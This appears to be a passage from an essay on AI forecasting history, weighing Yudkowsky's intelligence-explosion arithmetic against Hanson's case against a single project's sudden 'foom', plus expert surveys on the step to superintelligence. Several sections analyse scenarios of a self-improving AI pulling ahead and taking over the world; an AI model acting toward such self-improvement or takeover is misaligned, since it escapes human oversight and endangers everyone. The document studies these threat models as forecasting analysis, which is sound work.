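Karnofsky based the estimate mostly on other evidence. In an expert survey, the median year given for a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2024 and the mean was 2034, though he thought many of the answers were off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which problems remained. They were friends of his, and he admitted that they weren't a representative group and that readers couldn't check the conversations. But he did say what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer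 and more varied list of unsolved problems.

In his second post that month, for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy project, Karnofsky made a case for working on AI that didn't depend on sudden jumps. He wrote that rapid and unexpected improvement could make the risks worse, and that it might happen if a few breakthroughs had very general uses. He had once believed that current safety research would be useless by the time powerful AI arrived, because the methods would have changed too much. A real chance of transformative AI within 20 years weakened that objection, so his shorter timeline became an argument for studying existing systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and others, took that approach a month later.

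### Small fields and large ones

In a 2021 debate with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was still overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. Progress in Go could be fast, Christiano argued, because there had been "extremely little investment" in it. Brundage had made much the same adjustment for effort in February 2016. On this view, jumps should be common in neglected fields and rare in crowded ones, and powerful AI is likely to come from a crowded one. This helps explain why people could accept AlphaGo's success and still expect gradual progress.

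Atari games offered a small test in 2016, since more researchers had started working on them after DeepMind's first results. That spring Brundage extended the trend in scores and predicted that the best program's median score across several dozen games would reach 190–250% of a professional tester's by the end of the year. In January 2017 he reported two new DeepMind results, one near the bottom of that range and one near the top. In a later review he put the best score of 2016 at about 250% with settings tuned for each game but only about 150% without, so the forecast was right only if tuned programs counted.

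Christiano's argument also depends on what counts as the field. Few people were working on Go in 2014, but many were working on neural networks, and AlphaGo drew on both kinds of work.

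## From jumps on single tasks to general AI

An ImageNet score or a Go rating measures one ability. The first safety agendas were mostly about AI with a very wide range of abilities, and researchers can learn little about such a system from a jump on one task unless they know how the tasks are connected. Yudkowsky and Hanson had published opposite views on that connection by 2014, and both gave reasons that didn't depend on the size of any one jump.

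### How single tasks add up

Suppose general ability is average performance on 1,000 mental tasks, and AI masters each task overnight, on dates spread at random over twenty years. AI would then master about one task a week, and the average would rise almost in a straight line. Sudden jumps on single tasks are therefore compatible with smooth progress towards general AI.

The average would also jump if one new method improved performance on most of the tasks at once. Or a job might require all 1,000 tasks, so that an AI suddenly became able to do it when it mastered the last one, after twenty years of steady progress. Similarly, aircraft had been getting faster for years but had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they had enough range.

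In practice, people can often do the parts of a task that a machine can't. AI Impacts gives the example of navigation. Computers were better than people at finding a route long before they could drive safely, but self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation, because human drivers already use computers to find routes. People can't use every machine skill this way. For example, a person can't steer with a computer's reaction time.

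Whether jumps on single tasks are evidence for a jump in general AI depends on how many abilities one discovery can improve, and on whether AI is useful before it has all of them. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about the first question.

### Yudkowsky's argument from reinvestment

MIRI published Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in April 2013, twenty months before its agenda. MIRI's announcement, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), described the subject as one of the open problems in its research programme. The problem is how much an AI gains when it uses each improvement to look for more.

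Yudkowsky borrowed the letter k from reactor physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If each improvement to an AI leads to k more of the same size, the total gain from one initial improvement is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k), if k is below 1

At k = 0.5, the AI ends up with twice the initial gain, and at k = 0.9, with ten times the initial gain. At k = 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Yudkowsky described a "fizzle" when k is below 1 and a "combustion" when k is slightly above 1, and he compared the combustion to the growth of the world economy. He described an explosion when k is well above 1.

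The speed of self-improvement also depends on how long each round takes. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k, the number of neutrons produced for each neutron in the previous round, reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6% of them appeared after a delay. If the reaction hadn't needed those delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories is like the slow reaction, while one that can rewrite its own code or rent more computers is like the fast one. Yudkowsky used the reactor to explain the arithmetic and said he wasn't arguing from the analogy.

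### Evidence from human evolution

Nobody had measured k for an AI, so Yudkowsky looked at evolution, the one process known to have produced human intelligence. If intelligence becomes much harder to improve as it increases, the later steps should have taken evolution far longer. He saw no sign of this. By his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to reach modern humans.

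Yudkowsky also drew on the evolution of the human brain, which grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's even though it uses about 20% of the body's energy. He inferred that better designs had made additional brain tissue more valuable. If extra thinking had been worth little, natural selection would have favored smaller brains that used less energy as the design improved. Economists know a similar effect from lighting, where greater efficiency may lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

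An obvious objection is that time is a poor measure of effort, because natural selection may have favoured intelligence much more strongly in recent times. Yudkowsky replied with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone in a population of size N, and if it does spread, it takes about

2 ln(N) ÷ s generations

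In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through it and takes about 768 generations to do so. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06% and the time about 77,000 generations, or one and a half million years at twenty years a generation. Evolution would have almost stopped improving the brain if each mutation had given such a small advantage.

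Natural selection improved brains without those brains helping to design better ones, but an AI could help design its own improvements. Yudkowsky reasoned that if steady pressure from natural selection had produced steady gains, an AI improving itself should make accelerating gains. He expected such an AI either to stop improving without human help or to improve very rapidly, with few cases in between.

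The evidence from evolution is weaker than the mathematics suggests. AI Impacts objected in its 2018 review that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skills like physics. Humans are much better than apes at physics, but their advantage over earlier hominids in survival and reproduction is less clear. The mutation formula also measures reproductive success, and a slightly cleverer individual might have many more children if everyone is competing over cleverness. Yudkowsky conceded that this could have happened to some extent through competition for mates.

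Humans may also owe much of their success to language, which lets them build on each other's discoveries. That could be a one-time gain with no equivalent for AI. Yudkowsky reasonably doubted that such a young species had already passed every important threshold, but he acknowledged that claims about one-time gains are hard to test against historical growth.

Even if he was right about evolution, his argument is better evidence for fast growth than for a jump. He thought going from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence could take anything from seconds to years. He also wanted to know whether the early growth would be smooth or "jerky", because smooth growth would make slowly improving systems less worrying. That question is very close to whether the discontinuity premise is true, and the founder of MIRI treated it as open in 2013.

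### Why past trends might not continue

Yudkowsky had a separate reason not to extend trends like those in chess and Go to general AI. A trend is a good guide only while its causes stay the same. For example, the economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that a well-established relationship between inflation and unemployment had broken down once the US central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations.

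Computer speeds, for instance, had been doubling about every 18 months, and human engineers, whose brains didn't get any faster, were responsible for this. Suppose the engineers were programs running on the newest computers. After the first doubling, they would think twice as fast and need only 9 months for the next one, then 4.5:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

According to the calculation, computers would become infinitely fast after three years. Yudkowsky didn't believe the figure, since physical limits would prevent this, but he took the calculation as a sign that the trend should at least bend upwards once AI does the research.

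If so, Grace's survey is a fair guide to progress while people do the research, but it probably underestimates progress after that. The same objection applies to sudden results such as AlexNet and AlphaGo, which were also the work of human researchers. Anyone who sets aside the smooth trends for this reason therefore can't use AlphaGo as evidence of jumps in self-improving AI.

Hanson distrusted this kind of reasoning. He had argued in 2008 that it is very easy to invent theories about distant events, and that people should first check whether a theory is useful for nearby ones. He preferred to compare AI with earlier changes in the rate of growth, such as the beginnings of farming and industry. This comparison still led him to think that change could be rapid, with the world economy perhaps doubling every week to every month after the next such transition.

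Yudkowsky objected that everyone who argued from comparisons seemed to choose a different comparison. The objection is fair, but a theory of hidden causes allows at least as much choice, and he admitted that complicated models are hard to fit to so little data. He had no measurements of how much harder AI research becomes as AI improves, so his argument gives a reason to expect acceleration but can't be used to estimate how large it would be.

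### Hanson's case against one project

Hanson and Yudkowsky later published their 2008 debate as a book that also contains the 2013 report. After reading *Superintelligence*, Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 Overcoming Bias post, "I Still Don't Get Foom". "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI's sudden growth to great power.

Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people and that this might greatly speed up economic growth. But he rejected a local takeoff, in which a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources starts out weaker than one person with ordinary tools and within weeks becomes strong enough to take over the world.

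Hanson defined intelligence as being good at mental tasks on average. The brain does this with many specialised modules, and computers do it with libraries of software. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To become much better than everyone else at inventing things, a project would need much better versions of most of these modules. Hanson thought this would take more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

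The rest of the world would also be improving its modules, and companies usually sell their improvements to each other. Better software helps other developers write more software too, so it gives one project a lead only if it works much better inside that project than outside. A project could keep its inventions secret, but then it couldn't earn money by selling them.

Hanson's argument is strong if discoveries usually improve one module at a time, but much weaker if a single discovery can improve hundreds. If 1,000 modules each take an equal share of the time a job requires, making one of them infinitely fast shortens the job by only 0.1%. But a discovery that makes half of the modules ten times as fast shortens the job by 45%, so the system works about 1.8 times as fast.

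He thought such broad discoveries were rare. In nine years as an AI researcher, ending about 1994, he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable designs. He also expected little from any general theory of learning. In his view, a project could become much better at learning only by improving at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

Hanson did think sudden gains were plausible for brain emulations, which are computer copies of individual human brains, because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful. Grace gave the same reason for the size of the first atomic bomb, which had no useful weak version. Hanson set emulations aside in the post because he was discussing ordinary software.

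### What the results of 2012 to 2016 tested

The strongest evidence against Hanson's view would be a single design that greatly outperforms the alternatives on many unrelated tasks and lets one project pull ahead on all of them.

Part of this had already happened when Hanson wrote the post. Deep networks had beaten older methods in speech and image recognition, and DeepMind had used one network design for seven Atari games. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the choice of design makes little difference. Hanson could fairly reply that the networks had needed faster hardware, since he thought most software innovation depended on it.

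The results also showed that "module" could mean two things, a trained network or a learning method. A network trained for speech can't play Go, so a general system might still need thousands of trained networks. But if one learning method can produce most of them, researchers don't have to invent each one separately. The evidence up to 2016 therefore weakened Hanson's claim about hundreds of kinds of learning, although it didn't show that one trained system could do many different jobs.

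No project took the lead in AI as a whole. Other laboratories adopted deep networks within a couple of years, and several companies improved speech recognition in turn. DeepMind had a clear lead in Go, but that is one task. This evidence supports Hanson's conclusion better than it supports some of the reasons he gave for it.

Yudkowsky's view would be weakened if AI systems did much of the research on AI and progress still sped up very little, or if self-improving systems needed more and more effort for each gain. Neither could have happened by 2016, because no AI was doing a substantial share of AI research. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would be "astonished" if engineers took eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another ninety years to reach the human level. This prediction is clear enough to test, but nobody could have used the test to choose a research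 agenda in 2014.

Yudkowsky's views on local takeoff were easier to check. He expected one AI to pull ahead mainly because he thought returns on self-improvement would be very high, but he also thought it more likely if leading projects kept their work secret and used designs too different to share. In deep learning, groups published their methods and often their code, and similar networks worked in many laboratories. This made it easier for others to catch up, as Hanson would have expected. Yudkowsky had already moved a little in Hanson's direction by 2013, partly because he believed open-source chess programs had sped up progress. Grace couldn't find this effect in the ratings.

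### What researchers said about the step to superintelligence

Safety researchers could also ask what people working on AI expected. Müller and Bostrom surveyed them in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a short version of which had come out in 2014. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, would exist at some point. They then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty years.

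Müller and Bostrom sent the questions to four groups. The last two columns give the median answers:

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
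| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

People who had attended conferences on general AI considerably raised the overall estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. They supplied 42% of the replies and were much more confident than the other respondents. The most-cited authors put the chance at about 50%.

Müller and Bostrom read the results as giving a low probability to a fast takeoff. Bostrom's fast takeoffs last at most days, so a two-year period includes all of them and many of his moderate ones. Respondents therefore presumably thought a fast takeoff less likely than the median estimate of 10% for two years. On average, they gave 19% to the first two years, 43% to the next twenty-eight, and 38% to a later date or never.

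People who considered the idea confused were probably less likely to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses, too few to show whether the majority who hadn't replied disagreed with those who had. They said they aimed to find out what people believed, and that the answers weren't well-founded predictions.

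The other survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, soon after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted all 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Their definition was more demanding, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

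Respondents gave a median chance of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of that point. Half of the answers fell between 1% and 25%. The earlier survey had the same median, although its starting point and goal were slightly different. Most machine-learning researchers didn't expect an immediate leap to superintelligence.

The respondents thought a general speed-up was more likely. Their median estimate of the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically increase the rate of technological progress was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. A later version of the questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) gives a tenfold increase as an example of "dramatically". They were more sceptical of the argument for an intelligence explosion: 29% thought it more likely than not to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even, and 50% thought it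 was probably wrong. Many of them evidently expected very fast progress without accepting that argument.

The answers also depended heavily on wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people within 45 years. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the automation of every occupation, which is almost the same thing, the answer was 122 years. For the job of AI researcher, the estimates were between 80 and 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. But a machine that does every task better than people must also be better at AI research, so these answers can't all be right. The one about AI research matters most for a feedback loop. Because the respondents were so inconsistent about when AI will do the research, their forecasts are weak evidence about what happens two years later.

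### Dates and rates of progress

Hanson had found another way in which a question's wording affected forecasts. From 2012 he asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. They generally said less than 10%, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). At 10% every twenty years, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years, which AI Impacts put more cautiously at over a century. Around the same time, Müller and Bostrom asked directly for dates, and the median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040.

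The two answers could be consistent if progress accelerates. Suppose a field covers 10% of the distance in twenty years, and its pace doubles every decade. It covers about 13% in the next decade, 27% in the one after and 53% in the third, so it arrives in just under thirty more years without any jump. The constant-rate estimate assumes that progress won't accelerate, but Yudkowsky and his critics disagreed about whether it would.

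AI Impacts has given two conflicting accounts of whether Hanson's respondents saw acceleration. It wrote that only one of them had noticed any, and that this person worked in the slowest-moving subfield. On a later page, it wrote that 44% of those who answered this question reported acceleration. It is safer not to rely on either account, and Hanson's sample was small and informal in any case.

The 2016 survey gives better evidence. Of its respondents, 67% said that machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 10% said the opposite. The median career was six years long, so they were mostly describing the deep-learning boom. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the survey also used Hanson's approach as one of three ways to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, and that this method gave a date of 2052 when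 respondents judged deep learning or machine learning as a whole instead of a narrow subfield. Much of the difference between forecasts based on rates of progress and direct predictions of dates may therefore have come from asking specialists about their own small areas, where the remaining problems are most visible.

### AI Impacts' review of the arguments

In 2018, AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that general AI is more likely than other technologies to arrive with a large discontinuity. It found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so", and said that the question was open and that many people disagreed with its view.

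AI Impacts argued that the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion wouldn't, strictly speaking, produce a discontinuity, though it might feel like one to people living through it. It also argued that feedback loops are common, but very few become fast and persistent enough to dominate the world. AI Impacts said it would change its mind if someone found a strong reason to expect an exceptional loop, or a quantitative model based on current relationships that predicted very fast growth. Yudkowsky had called for similar models five years earlier.

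Another argument was that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, either still undiscovered or already present in deep learning. The reviewers replied that people had invented many simple things without causing large jumps. They also considered that once developers have one advanced AI, they can run many copies. But this is true of all software, and the copies usually replace a slightly worse program that also has many copies. Copying can make a jump bigger, but it doesn't explain what caused it.

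Steady technical progress could also produce a jump by crossing a threshold of usefulness, as when boats become just good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts expected people to see valuable thresholds coming and spend so heavily to reach them that the cost would use up much of the gain. It admitted that this argument was theoretical and had little evidence behind it. The argument also works only if developers know roughly where the threshold is, and nobody knew that for general AI.

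Many of the replies rest on the argument that if a given feature of AI caused jumps, other technologies with that feature should have jumped too, and they rarely did. These replies depend on the low base rate that AI Impacts assumed at the time, when it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. Two years later, Grace reported ten events that had each caused a jump of at least a hundred years, which weakens the replies, though large jumps were still uncommon.

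AI Impacts also wrote that one substantial discontinuity in recent AI, on a measure people had already worked on, would make it expect more. It had in mind AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for several board games, which it hadn't investigated. Neither AlexNet nor AlphaGo was close to ten years ahead of its best available trend, so neither clearly meets that condition. After the review, the discontinuity premise remained possible, but there was no good argument for treating it as likely.

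### Why a lead of a few months can matter

Even an important jump in AI can now look trivial when measured in years of past progress. Suppose a new model in 2026 is seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and AlphaGo's four or five years. In chess, seven months of progress at the old rate added about 29 Elo points, enough to raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 54%. But the same lead is a much larger gain in a field that improves quickly. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, a model seven months ahead could handle tasks more than three times as long as the trend predicted. A ten-year jump would be 30 doublings, which would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of more than 100,000 years. Whatever the exact rate, an organisation that expected to have a year to secure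 its software against such a model would have only five months.
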